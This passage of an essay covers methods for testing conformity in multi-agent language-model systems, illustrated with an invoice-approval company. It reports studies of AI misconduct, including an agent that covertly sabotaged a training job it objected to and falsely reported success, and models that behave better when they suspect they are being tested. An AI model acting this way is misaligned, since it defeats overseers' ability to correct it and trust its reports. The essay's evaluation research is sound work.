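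A model may also decide to refuse first and then mention a test as one of its reasons, in which case the mention is a result of the decision rather than its cause.

Small samples add to the problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run a training job to which the agent had objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced a file so that the job would do nothing, then reported success. It interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. If it had not interfered in one of those seven runs, the two rates would have been equal. Gemini was also the most suspicious of the twelve models tested and by far the most prone to covert sabotage, but the researchers rightly decline to infer that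 one caused the other.

Testing whether suspicion affects behaviour requires changing the suspicion and measuring what the model then does. Researchers have done this by editing models' reasoning, with conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and others in which inserting or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, while similar edits in a 2025 study they cite by Schoen and others changed how often models took covert actions.

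Other researchers have altered the model's internal activity. Anthropic, for example, suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that are associated with fake or suspicious content. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its good behaviour. The Longterm Wiki puts the increase in misaligned behaviour at 1 to 9 percentage points, from zero.

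The two kinds of result may be compatible, because a sentence about being tested differs from the recognition that produced it. Deleting the sentence may leave the recognition in place, and inserting it may not convince the model. A small effect from editing text therefore shows that the sentence has little influence, but not how much the recognition has. Changing internal activity may affect the recognition more directly, but risks disturbing other things. When Heidari and colleagues pushed their models' activity strongly in one direction, Qwen3-32B sometimes returned an empty reply.

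It seems reasonable to conclude that evaluation awareness influences some models in some settings, but to distrust any estimate of the effect's size that comes from sorting runs. Most of this evidence also concerns refusals and sabotage. An agent that becomes more careful about harmful requests when it suspects a test may not become more or less willing to follow a majority.

### Which way the bias runs

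Agents that recognise a test may behave better or worse than they would in deployment. Readers of safety tests usually worry about the first, and Sonnet 4.5 fits that pattern. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model that detects a test may also comply more readily with harmful requests, because nobody seems likely to get hurt. For instance, a model running a simulated vending business cited its customers being simulated.

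The direction of the effect can depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* compares runs in which Qwen3-32B reasoned that the request was testing its ability to follow instructions with runs in which it reasoned that the request was testing its limits. Compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the first group. The runs were again grouped by the model's own reasoning rather than assigned at random, so what the model suspected may partly reflect how the request was worded. Still, the difference is a good reason not to record awareness as a simple yes or no.

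In a conformity experiment, an agent that suspects a test of accuracy may check its answer more carefully and ignore the majority. An agent that recognises Asch's design may realise that the majority is planted and reasonably disregard it, or it may conform because students do so in the familiar account of the experiment. An agent that suspects a test of cooperation may agree with everything its colleagues write. The invoice company doesn't know which of these its agents would do, so it can't correct the laboratory figure by adding or subtracting a standard allowance for suspicion.

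### Disguising the test

One remedy is to make the experiment look like routine work. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models controlling a robot would carry out innocent-sounding instructions that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as putting a Salmonella culture in the wrong fridge. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks from the same shift before each dangerous one. An experiment on invoices could do the same by giving agents a batch of ordinary documents to process before the forged one.

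The prompt may contain cues to the experiment that are easy to remove. The PIMMUR researchers recommend against asking directly about the behaviour under study, for example by asking whether an agent's opinion of another will now be positive or negative. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing instructions telling models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models.

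The same paper finds that awareness depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario looks. This agrees with the institute's comparison and limits how well researchers can disguise an experiment. Even if they imitate the accounts software perfectly, an experiment that needs 45 of 50 agents to approve an obvious forgery is still strange. Making the forgery less obvious would help, but it would also make the right answer less clear, and Asch's method depends on a clear answer.

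Disguising a test can also hide a model's suspicion without removing it. The institute ran its scenarios with Petri, an automated testing tool in which one language model plays the users and the software around the model under test. When the tested model expresses suspicion, Petri can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Souly and colleagues point out that this may lead to a version in which Petri merely fails to detect the suspicion. They therefore report the model's awareness of being tested in the final version of each conversation, in any version, and on average across all versions. A paper that reports only the final version will make its test look more convincing than it was.

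### Building tests from production data

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by starting from records of real use. OpenAI has tried this, and the Longterm Wiki reports that the company's production evaluations of December 2025 found far lower rates of awareness of being tested than its pre-release tests did.

The invoice company could take an invoice that its agents have already processed, along with the supplier's messages and the other agents' verdicts. It would start a fresh copy of one agent at the point just before that agent gave its verdict, and change only the verdicts the copy sees, so that 45 of the other agents approve. The company would switch off payments but use only genuine documents. For comparison, it would also run the same invoice with the original verdicts.

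This works well for a single decision but less well for a group. If the agent's verdict differs from the one in the log, the log can't show how its colleagues would have reacted. Live agents then have to take over, and the rest of the run is a simulation again. Old records also contain few examples of rare events. If the company has never received a sophisticated forgery, it has to invent one, and that document may look out of place among the real ones.

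### Reporting results by level of awareness

However they disguise the experiment, researchers should report how many agents voiced suspicion and whether the finding holds when those agents are excluded. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) provides an example, though not from research on group behaviour. It found that models were more open about a hint's influence when the hint came from the user than when it came from a tool. Models also suspected a test slightly more often in the user condition, which might have explained the difference. However, the gap remained after the researchers removed the runs flagged for suspicion. For Kimi K2.6, one of the most suspicious models, it widened from 0.215 to 0.241.

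They add that the judge that flagged the runs may have made errors and that removing runs can bias the comparison. That bias would be serious in a conformity experiment. If agents become suspicious mainly when the majority is plainly wrong, removing the suspicious runs leaves mostly those where the majority's error is less obvious. The results should therefore appear both with and without the flagged runs, along with the number of runs in each group. Neither version accounts for suspicion that the agents never stated.

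A better design assigns the cue at random. Some runs would include a line in the prompt stating that this is an evaluation, others a line stating that the system is live, and the rest neither. Random assignment spreads crude and subtle invoices evenly across the groups, so a difference in conformity between the groups must come from the wording. Such lines can strongly affect recognition. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark evaluations, and telling it that the interaction was an evaluation raised its marking rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0 to 94.3 per cent.

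The line about a live system is the weaker of the two, because real offices seldom tell their staff that the work is real, and an agent may find the assurance suspicious. Comparing these runs with those that have neither line shows whether the assurance raised suspicion. If all three groups follow the majority equally often, suspicion of a test is unlikely to have produced the result. If the agents told that they are in a test conform much less than the others, the company can't predict how its deployed agents will behave without knowing how often they will suspect they are being tested.

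## Raising the stakes

Telling an agent that a system is live gives it a reason to think its choice matters, but the agent still has nothing of its own to lose. A student who earns a franc for each correct answer can spend the money, whereas an invoice agent that approves a forgery loses nothing, and its run may be over before the company notices. An experimenter who wants to raise the stakes therefore has to specify whether they are stakes for the agent or for others, such as the company.

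Stakes can be real, described in the prompt and documents, or believed by the agent. A simulated invoice for 40,000 euros has high described stakes but no real ones. If an agent mistakes a real payment for a drill, the real stakes are high but the agent believes there are none. Experimenters can set the real and described stakes directly, but they can only infer what the agent believes, using the same imperfect tools used to measure evaluation awareness.

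A simple model of human choice helps to show what could matter to an agent without money. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, write the value of an action to a person as

U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v)

Here a is the action and v is the sum at stake. W is the effect on the person's wealth. M is the moral benefit or burden, which also depends on social norms (n) and on how closely others are watching (s). An agent that keeps no money has no W. But v also appears in M, because a larger sum can mean greater harm to others, and a model trained on human writing may respond to that. An operator can also give the agent a substitute for W, such as the goal of maximising profit.

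### Paying people to resist a majority

Asch's students may have followed the majority because they gained nothing by being right. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) tested this idea in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*. They found that rewarding accuracy reduced conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard.

*The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes a study by Baron and colleagues in which ninety people each did two eyewitness tasks, picking someone out of a line-up and describing male figures, alongside two confederates who agreed on a wrong answer. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12 per cent for accuracy. On the easy version, people without this incentive conformed about as often as Asch's students had, while the incentive cut the rate by about half, to 15 per cent. On the hard version, the incentive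 increased conformity. Franzen and Mader point out that ninety people is a small sample for four conditions, although Baron and colleagues also found the increase on hard tasks in a second study.

A likely explanation is that people conform for different reasons. Someone who can see the right answer may go along with the majority to avoid standing out, and a reward for accuracy gives them a reason to speak up. People who can't see the right answer may instead treat the majority's answer as evidence, and rely on it more when accuracy is rewarded.

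Franzen and Mader ran a larger test with 210 people at the University of Bern. Each sat with five confederates and judged ten sets of lines, and the confederates gave the same wrong answer on six of them. Everyone received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and about half also earned a franc for every correct answer. The error rate on the six sets was 33 per cent without the extra payment (1.97 errors per person) and 25 per cent with it (1.47 errors per person).

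They argue that this casts doubt on earlier reports that incentives increase conformity. But their result agrees with what Baron and colleagues found for easy tasks. Participants who want the franc can look at the lines again, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when looking harder doesn't help. One of the contrary results they cite is also easy to reconcile with their own. In online experiments by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them choose that answer more often. Copying the popular answer is a sensible way to earn a dollar when you don't know the answer yourself.

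The same reasoning applies to invoices. Suppose an agent's colleagues read documents correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the agent must rely either on its own reading or on theirs. It should ignore them if it is right 95 per cent of the time alone, and follow them if it is right 60 per cent of the time. An agent that cares more about accuracy when more money is involved will conform less on documents it reads better than its colleagues do, and more on documents it reads worse. A test that mixes the two kinds of document could find no average effect of stakes even if both effects were large, because they run in opposite directions.

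### Whether laboratory behaviour generalises

Economists have argued for decades about whether results like these hold outside the laboratory. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) describes a talk List attended in the 1990s on whether students collude in the laboratory. List asked whether live traders would behave the same way, and the others present dismissed the question as naive.

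Levitt and List later named five things besides money that influence behaviour in experiments: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. Their main example is a study of sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more, even though they didn't have to. At a card show, where dealers didn't know anyone was recording them, price had little connection to quality unless the buyer could verify it and might come back.

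The evidence on stakes was more mixed. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give to another. Levitt and List cite a study in which raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median gift from 40 to 20 per cent, and another in which raising it from $10 to $40 made no visible difference. An experimenter who tried only the smaller increase would have concluded that stakes don't matter.

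The economist Colin Camerer wrote the best-known reply. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) report in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that Camerer distinguished a "science view", in which experiments look for general principles and need not match any particular setting, from a "policy view", in which they must match one. Camerer also argued that experimenters can change most features of a laboratory study to resemble a chosen setting, and that there was no evidence of such tailored studies failing.

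Camerer also counted how often laboratory and field results differed, according to a student's term paper, *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024). Apart from the card study, Camerer found one clear difference among six closely matched comparisons and two among more than 20 looser ones. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* argues that one failure in six is already a reason for caution, and that failing to find a significant difference does not show that two settings agree. It also reanalyses List's raw data on cheating and finds a significant difference between laboratory and field, which Camerer had set aside because it had not been tested for significance.

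Kessler and Vesterlund think that both sides agree on more than the dispute suggests, because experiments mostly aim to find the direction of an effect rather than its size. They write an outcome as a function of everything that causes it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Suppose X₁ is the size of the majority and Y is the chance that an agent approves a forgery. The size of X₁'s effect on Y carries over to any new setting only if the effect is linear and doesn't depend on the other causes of Y. The direction of the effect carries over as long as Y keeps moving the same way as X₁ grows and the other causes don't reverse it. Al-Ubaydli and List agree that laboratories are better at finding directions than exact values.

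The invoice company has to take the policy view because it wants to know about one office. Kessler and Vesterlund's weaker condition would let the company trust the direction of a result without matching every detail. That condition plausibly holds for the effect of a majority, which seldom makes people less likely to give its answer. But it is a poor assumption for the effect of stakes on conformity, which Baron and colleagues reversed just by making the task harder. A laboratory task with a clear right answer is usually easier than the documents that cause trouble in an office, so the effect could reverse there too.

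### Multiplying the payoffs

Experiments on language models add another difficulty, because changing the stated stakes can affect behaviour even when it should make no difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, trying to minimise their penalties. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player got 0 and the other got 10. The researchers then multiplied all four penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

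In standard game theory, multiplying every penalty by the same factor should not change the behavior of a player who cares only about the penalties. Betrayal still brings the smaller penalty whatever the other player does. Han and colleagues tested five models in five languages over a total of 10,000 games, with each agent's prompt describing it as either cooperative or selfish. In every model, cooperation changed with the size of the penalties by more than chance would explain.

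The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points more often agents cooperated when the prompt called them cooperative instead of selfish. "Tiny penalties" means no penalty was above 1.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale (%) | Highest (%) | Difference (points) | Effect of "cooperative", tiny penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1 | 45.2 | 8.1 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
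| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2 | 87.2 | 19.0 | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9 | 49.4 | 9.5 | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 91.0 | 63.6 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly betrayed when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT also became more cooperative as the penalties grew, while Qwen became slightly less so. Because the models moved in different directions, the average across all five differs by only 15.4 points between scales, much less than Grok's own change. Even more surprisingly, with tiny penalties, every model cooperated more when its prompt called it selfish.

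Most of the large changes in cooperation happened among the smallest penalties, and going from ordinary penalties to huge ones had no consistent effect across the models, so the results don't show that Grok cooperates when the stakes are high. The smallest penalties are also decimals, such as 0.06, and Han and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written. A simple follow-up would describe the same loss as 0.06 euros and as 6 cents, so that any difference in cooperation would come from the notation rather than the stakes.

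The invoice company should run this kind of check before it tests the effect of higher stakes. If agents approve different invoices when the software lists the same amounts in thousands of euros, then any difference in how they treat a 50-euro invoice and a 50,000-euro one could come from the way the number is written rather than the amount of money.

### Abstract gambles and realistic decisions

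Larger sums do affect several frontier models in a more orderly way. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched between the two. A model that switches at the gamble's average payoff is risk-neutral, and one that accepts less to avoid the gamble is risk-averse.

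When the average payoff was $10, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of it to avoid risk. At $10 million they would give up about 15 per cent, which means they would take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10 to 24 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8 per cent. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout. Rewording a similar gamble with small payoffs in tokens had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so testing only the wording would not have revealed its response to larger sums.

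In another test, the payoffs were tokens with no stated value, and the researchers then added a short explanation of what the tokens would bring. For example, the tokens would determine how many processor cores the model received, or each would be worth $10 to a person. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one explanation, nearly always by becoming more cautious. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't respond to any. Nobody received cores or dollars, and the researchers didn't try to convince the models that anyone would.

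They also compared these abstract gambles with 13 detailed scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI system's freedom to act without review. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse only in one about investing teachers' pensions. That scenario offers a sure annual return of 5.5 per cent or an even chance of 12 or 2 per cent. Opus 5 acknowledged that the gamble paid more on average but chose the sure return, explaining that a shortfall would harm retired teachers who had little chance to recover from it.

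The detailed pension scenario contains information that the abstract gamble lacks, including who bears the loss and what duties a fund manager has, so the difference between the two versions may not come from making the choice feel real. A careful human adviser would also treat the two differently, even if they thought neither was real. Mikaelson and colleagues write that it is unclear what it means for a language model to treat a task as "real", and they take no position on whether the models thought their choices had actual consequences. They also warn that choices between gambles may not predict what agents do in longer tasks.

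Neither this study nor the one on payoff scaling gave agents a majority to follow, so they can't show whether higher stakes make agents conform more or less. They do show that a company should test the model it will use with the sums that model will handle. Tests of Opus 5 would poorly predict how GPT-5.6 Sol behaves, as would a trial of either model with $10 invoices if the real sums were $10 million.

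### What a sentence about stakes tests

The easiest way to raise the stakes in an experiment on agents is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as "A wrong decision will cost the company 40,000 euros." If the agents then conform less, the cause could be the stated cost, the implied instruction to be careful, or a suspicion that they are being tested.

Extra conditions would help separate the effect of the stakes from that of an instruction to be careful. Some agents could be told to check each document carefully, with no mention of money. Others could see the 40,000 euros only in the invoice total, where a deployed agent would see it. If the instruction works as well as the warning, the experiment has only confirmed that agents follow instructions.

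Testing the response to words is still worthwhile because a deployed agent also learns about stakes through words. It reads an amount, a contract or a message from the payment system, and never feels the loss of the money. But the invoice office doesn't use the added sentence. In research on human witnesses, Foster, Libkuman and colleagues (1994), in *Consequentiality and Eyewitness Person Identification*, made the stakes part of the situation by leading some participants to believe that a staged video showed an actual bank robbery and that their identification of the robber would influence the trial. The equivalent for agents is a file in which every document is consistent with a large payment being due.

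Real consequences can also change the outcome without changing what any agent believes. Levitt and List note that, outside the laboratory, sophisticated people try to exploit the predictable mistakes of others. A fraudster who learns that the company's agents approve whatever most of their colleagues approve has a reason to get a few early approvals by any means. Nobody does this in an experiment with imaginary money. Even if the agents were just as easily led in the experiment as in deployment, the company would lose far more in deployment.

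### Varying the words and the consequences separately

To separate the effects of described and real stakes, an experimenter has to vary both. In the simplest design, the prompt either mentions the money at stake or doesn't, and approval either triggers a payment or doesn't. The experimenter randomly assigns each run to one of the four combinations.

| Prompt | After approval | What the combination adds | Main problem |
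|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of stakes | Nothing | The baseline rate of conformity | It is the least like deployment |
| Describes money at stake | Nothing | The response to the description alone | The description is false |
| No mention of stakes | Payment | The effect of consequences the prompt didn't announce | Others can lose money through an agent that nobody warned |
| Describes money at stake | Payment | Whether the description and the consequences strengthen or weaken each other | Mistakes cost real money |

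Each combination needs two versions of every forged invoice, one showing the agent that 45 colleagues have approved it and one showing no verdicts. The difference between the two approval rates measures conformity. Without the second version, an experimenter could confuse independence with general caution. Suppose agents who read nothing about stakes approve 10 per cent of forgeries when they see no verdicts and 40 per cent when they see the majority's approval. For agents who read about the money, the rates are 2 per cent and 32 per cent. The warning has prevented some bad payments, but the majority still adds 30 points in both cases. The experiment should also include genuine invoices that the majority has wrongly rejected, because a cautious agent will tend to side with the majority on these and an independent one won't.

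Some models will refuse to choose, which is neither following the majority nor resisting it. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Opus 5.5 did this at very high rates. An invoice agent might similarly refer the decision on a large payment to a person, and the experimenter should record this as a separate response.

Let C be the conformity rate, with a first subscript of 1 if the prompt describes the stakes and a second subscript of 1 if payments go through. Then

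effect of the description alone = C₁₀ − C₀₀

effect of the payments alone = C₀₁ − C₀₀

interaction = C₁₁ − C₁₀ − C₀₁ + C₀₀

Suppose the four conformity rates are 30 per cent at baseline, 22 with only the description, 28 with only the payments, and 16 with both. The description alone lowers conformity by 8 points, and the payments alone lower it by 2. When the prompt describes the payments, they lower conformity by 6 points, so the interaction is −4 points. Agents that have read about the money may, for instance, be more attentive when a bank reports that it is gone.

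A payment can't affect an agent's first decision, because it happens afterwards. If approval rates on the first invoice differ by more than chance between runs with and without payments, the agents' inputs must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the test software looks different from the live system. The company can therefore study first decisions without risking money, as long as it reproduces the live text exactly.

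Real payments start to matter once the agents see their results, such as a bank confirmation, a falling balance or a supplier's complaint. The company could fake these messages too, but it would have to guess how the supplier would react, because only real transactions produce unscripted reactions.

Experiments with real payments are expensive, though. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in wrong approvals from 33 to 25 per cent, as in Bern, an experimenter needs about 500 forged invoices in each group. If both groups make real payments, the agents will pay about 290 forgeries, which at 1,000 euros each would cost 290,000 euros unless the company could recover the money. Sending the forged payments to an account the company owns would avoid the loss, but it would also make the stakes much less real.

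The conditions without payments cost less, but one of them requires lying to the agents. Levitt and List note that economists disapprove of deceiving their subjects, usually because people who expect lies stop believing the instructions. The same could happen with agents that keep or share notes. An agent that has recorded ten false warnings may ignore an eleventh that is genuine. Wrongly rejecting genuine invoices can also harm small suppliers that are waiting for their money and never agreed to take part in an experiment.

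The company can avoid the lie by telling all the agents that some approvals will trigger payments, then choosing at random which ones do. Anthropic made one run in four binding in a market it set up for agents. The statement is true in every run, and the agents receive identical text until the first consequence arrives. The company can limit the binding runs to small sums and to suppliers that have agreed to take part. But an agent told that a payment may not happen could treat it less seriously than one in an ordinary office, where every approval takes effect. The company should therefore also vary the stated share of binding runs and check whether conformity changes with it.

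## Hiding information and giving agents competing goals

Higher stakes give an agent more reason to decide correctly, but they don't help it judge whose evidence to trust. The agents in the opinion study didn't face that problem because they all had the same information. In an office, an agent may know something the others don't. It may not know another agent's goal. For example, a supplier's agent that vouches for an invoice may have instructions to get it paid. An agent may also depend on an unreliable source, such as a colleague that reports checks it never made.

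### When following others is right

Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that an invoice is genuine. Seven other agents mark it as forged, and each of them is right 70 per cent of the time. Should the first agent change its verdict?

Assume that forged and genuine invoices are equally common, so the odds were even before anyone read the documents. The agent's own reading then puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of genuine. A peer that is right 70 per cent of the time calls 70 per cent of forged invoices forged, and also 30 per cent of genuine ones, so each such verdict multiplies the odds by 3/7. If all seven peers judged independently, the odds become

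99 × (3/7)⁷ ≈ 0.26

which is a probability of about 21 per cent. The agent should change its verdict, even though it is far more reliable than any one of its peers. Six independent peers would have been enough. But if the seven are copies that share one judgement, six of their verdicts add nothing, and the odds are

99 × 3/7 ≈ 42

or about 98 per cent, so the agent should stand firm. It sees the same seven verdicts in both cases.

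Most real groups lie somewhere between the two. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten language models acting as judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent sources is k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ], where k is the number of sources and ρ is their correlation. With the same correlation, the seven peers count as about three independent ones, which leaves the agent about 88 per cent sure. This figure is rough because the formula was derived for numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no verdicts. If the peers' errors are correlated because all seven copied one source, each with its own random mistakes, the agent should be about 95 per cent sure. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the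 average correlation is not enough, since it matters whether most judges share an error or only a few do.

Using models from several companies only partly reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, but that accurate models do too, even when they come from different developers.

Strong models can do this kind of arithmetic when given the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them exactly how much reports from the same source depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly as probability theory requires. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of one report the weight of 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting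 probability. An instruction to count each source once, a common remedy for double counting, made Opus 5.5 and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because it led them to discard evidence. An invoice agent seldom gets such numbers, and it may not know whether its seven colleagues read the delivery note or only the first colleague's verdict.

### What a test with a right answer leaves out

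In Asch's design, the majority is wrong in every scored round, so anyone who follows it makes a mistake. A high conformity rate shows that wrong colleagues would mislead the agent, but not how often colleagues will be wrong. An agent that never yields to the majority would get a perfect score, but in an office with seven independent peers it would do worse than an agent that yields when it should. This kind of experiment therefore can't show whether conformity in deployment helps or harms.

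*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) addresses half of this problem by giving each model two scores. Resistance is the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers all give the right one. Across 23 open-weight models, instructions designed to reduce conformity raised resistance only by lowering receptivity. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, resistance rose by 7.9 percentage points and receptivity fell by 15.3 when models were asked to reflect.

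These figures show when such an instruction would be worth using. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the agent is right and its peers are wrong, and suppose the peers are right in all the others. The instruction then changes the agent's accuracy in those cases by

7.9q − 15.3(1 − q)

points, which is positive only if q is above about 0.66. It would help an agent that is right in 80 per cent of its disagreements and harm one that is right in half of them. The company has to find q in its own records, because a test with scripted peers sets q in advance.

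Asking models to reason first was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity. In subjects where the models could usually work out the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On hard science questions and questions of factual recall, it improved one at the expense of the other, as the other methods did. An invoice agent can check a total by adding up the lines, but it can't work out by reasoning alone whether a lorry arrived.

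Soffer and colleagues found that each model they tested conformed most on the tasks that were hardest for the other models. If the models were using their peers' answers as evidence, some of the conformity that these tests count as weakness was good judgement, applied to peers that the experimenters had designed to be unreliable.

### Facts that only one agent holds

A majority is a poor guide when its members lack the decisive facts. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and the facts held by single members favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the method to language models. In one of its tasks, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City and East Town are well supplied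 and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. Two of these facts together imply that water will soon cover the bridge to West City, and the other two together imply that a fire lies on the route to East Town. North Hill is the right choice because it still has a driveway, but no agent can work that out alone.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had every fact.

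Anthropic ran a similar experiment on newer models for its August 2026 paper. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments or two job candidates, and then voted. Each model was tested over 400 episodes. A majority chose the right option in about 85 per cent of episodes for groups running Claude Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36 per cent for the other models, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

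A group can fail because nobody mentions the decisive fact or because nobody acts on it. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Merely telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy only from about 23 to 37 per cent on three tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 80 per cent when, before anyone voted, each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong.

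The effects of other remedies depended on the model. Instructing one agent in four to dissent raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23 to 49 per cent, but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89 to 31 per cent. Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 points in groups of three and less than one point in groups of seven, although groups of different sizes worked on different tasks.

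These percentages don't measure how often deployed groups go wrong. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents solved it at least 80 per cent of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time when they didn't. This selects for tasks in which the shared facts mislead. In an invoice office, the shared documents may usually support the right answer, and then an agent does no harm by going along with its colleagues. The company needs to know how often only one agent has a decisive document, which it can count from its records of which agents opened each document.

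### Letting one model see everything

A single agent with all the facts shows how well a group could do if its members shared everything they knew. Early studies of social interaction often used such an agent to simulate the group itself, which it does badly. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of simulating a conversation with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now long out of date. In one, a single model knew both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole dialogue. In the other, each character was a separate agent that knew only its own side.

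When the characters haggled over second-hand goods, 94 per cent of the scripted conversations ended in a deal, compared with 30 per cent of the conversations between separate agents. In another task, two strangers had to find out whether they had a friend in common. On average, the friend's name came up 13 per cent of the way through the scripts and 39 per cent of the way through the conversations between separate agents. The model writing each script had both characters' lists of friends, so it could have a character mention the shared name.

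Access to private facts doesn't explain the whole difference. In a third version, separate agents could read each other's goals and secrets. They did about as well as the script at finding the friend, but still did worse at haggling. The script's single author also controls both parties' decisions and can make them agree. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the scripts, after which separate agents closed 93 per cent of deals, probably because they had become more agreeable rather than better at negotiating. A high rate of agreement is therefore a doubtful sign of success, since a buyer and a seller whose prices are far apart have good reason to walk away.

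Later work found a similar gap in far stronger models. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two programming requests either to one agent or to two agents working in parallel, each with one request and unaware of the other. Some pairs of requests were complementary, which meant the two pieces of code had to fit together. Others were contradictory, which meant the obvious solutions clashed, although a programmer who knew both requests could satisfy them. Splitting the work lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 86 to 57 per cent on complementary pairs and from 62 to 16 per cent on contradictory ones.

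Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and giving them a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. A company that tests its system by giving one agent the whole file will miss these problems.

### When the informed agents give no signal

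An agent may also fail to learn from others because there is nothing to learn from their behaviour. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) had 11 models repeat nine published experiments in operations management to test whether models can imitate people. One of the experiments is also relevant to how agents themselves behave.

In that experiment, four customers decide in turn whether to buy a product, and each purchase lengthens the wait for later customers. Some customers know whether the product is good. The rest can try to infer its quality from the wait, since a longer wait suggests that informed customers have bought it.

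None of the models reproduced both effects. In three small models, the errors began with the informed customers. They only had to compare the payoff from buying with the $4 they would keep by not buying, but they made the better choice in 39, 69 and 70 per cent of cases. Even a perfect reasoner later in the queue could therefore have learned little about quality from their purchases.

That explanation doesn't fit the stronger models. Uninformed customers simulated by Qwen 72B bought almost every time the wait was short, treating it as a convenience and never as a warning. Those simulated by GPT-4 understood that a short wait was a warning, but treated a long wait only as a drawback. Both models failed at the group level, and only separate scores for the informed and uninformed customers showed where the failure came from.

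These models are old, and newer ones may be able to do the task. But an invoice company could easily misread its own test in the same way. If the agents that have read the contract approve invoices almost at random, it is sensible for another agent to ignore their verdicts, but a coordination measure would count this as a failure.

### Sources that mislead

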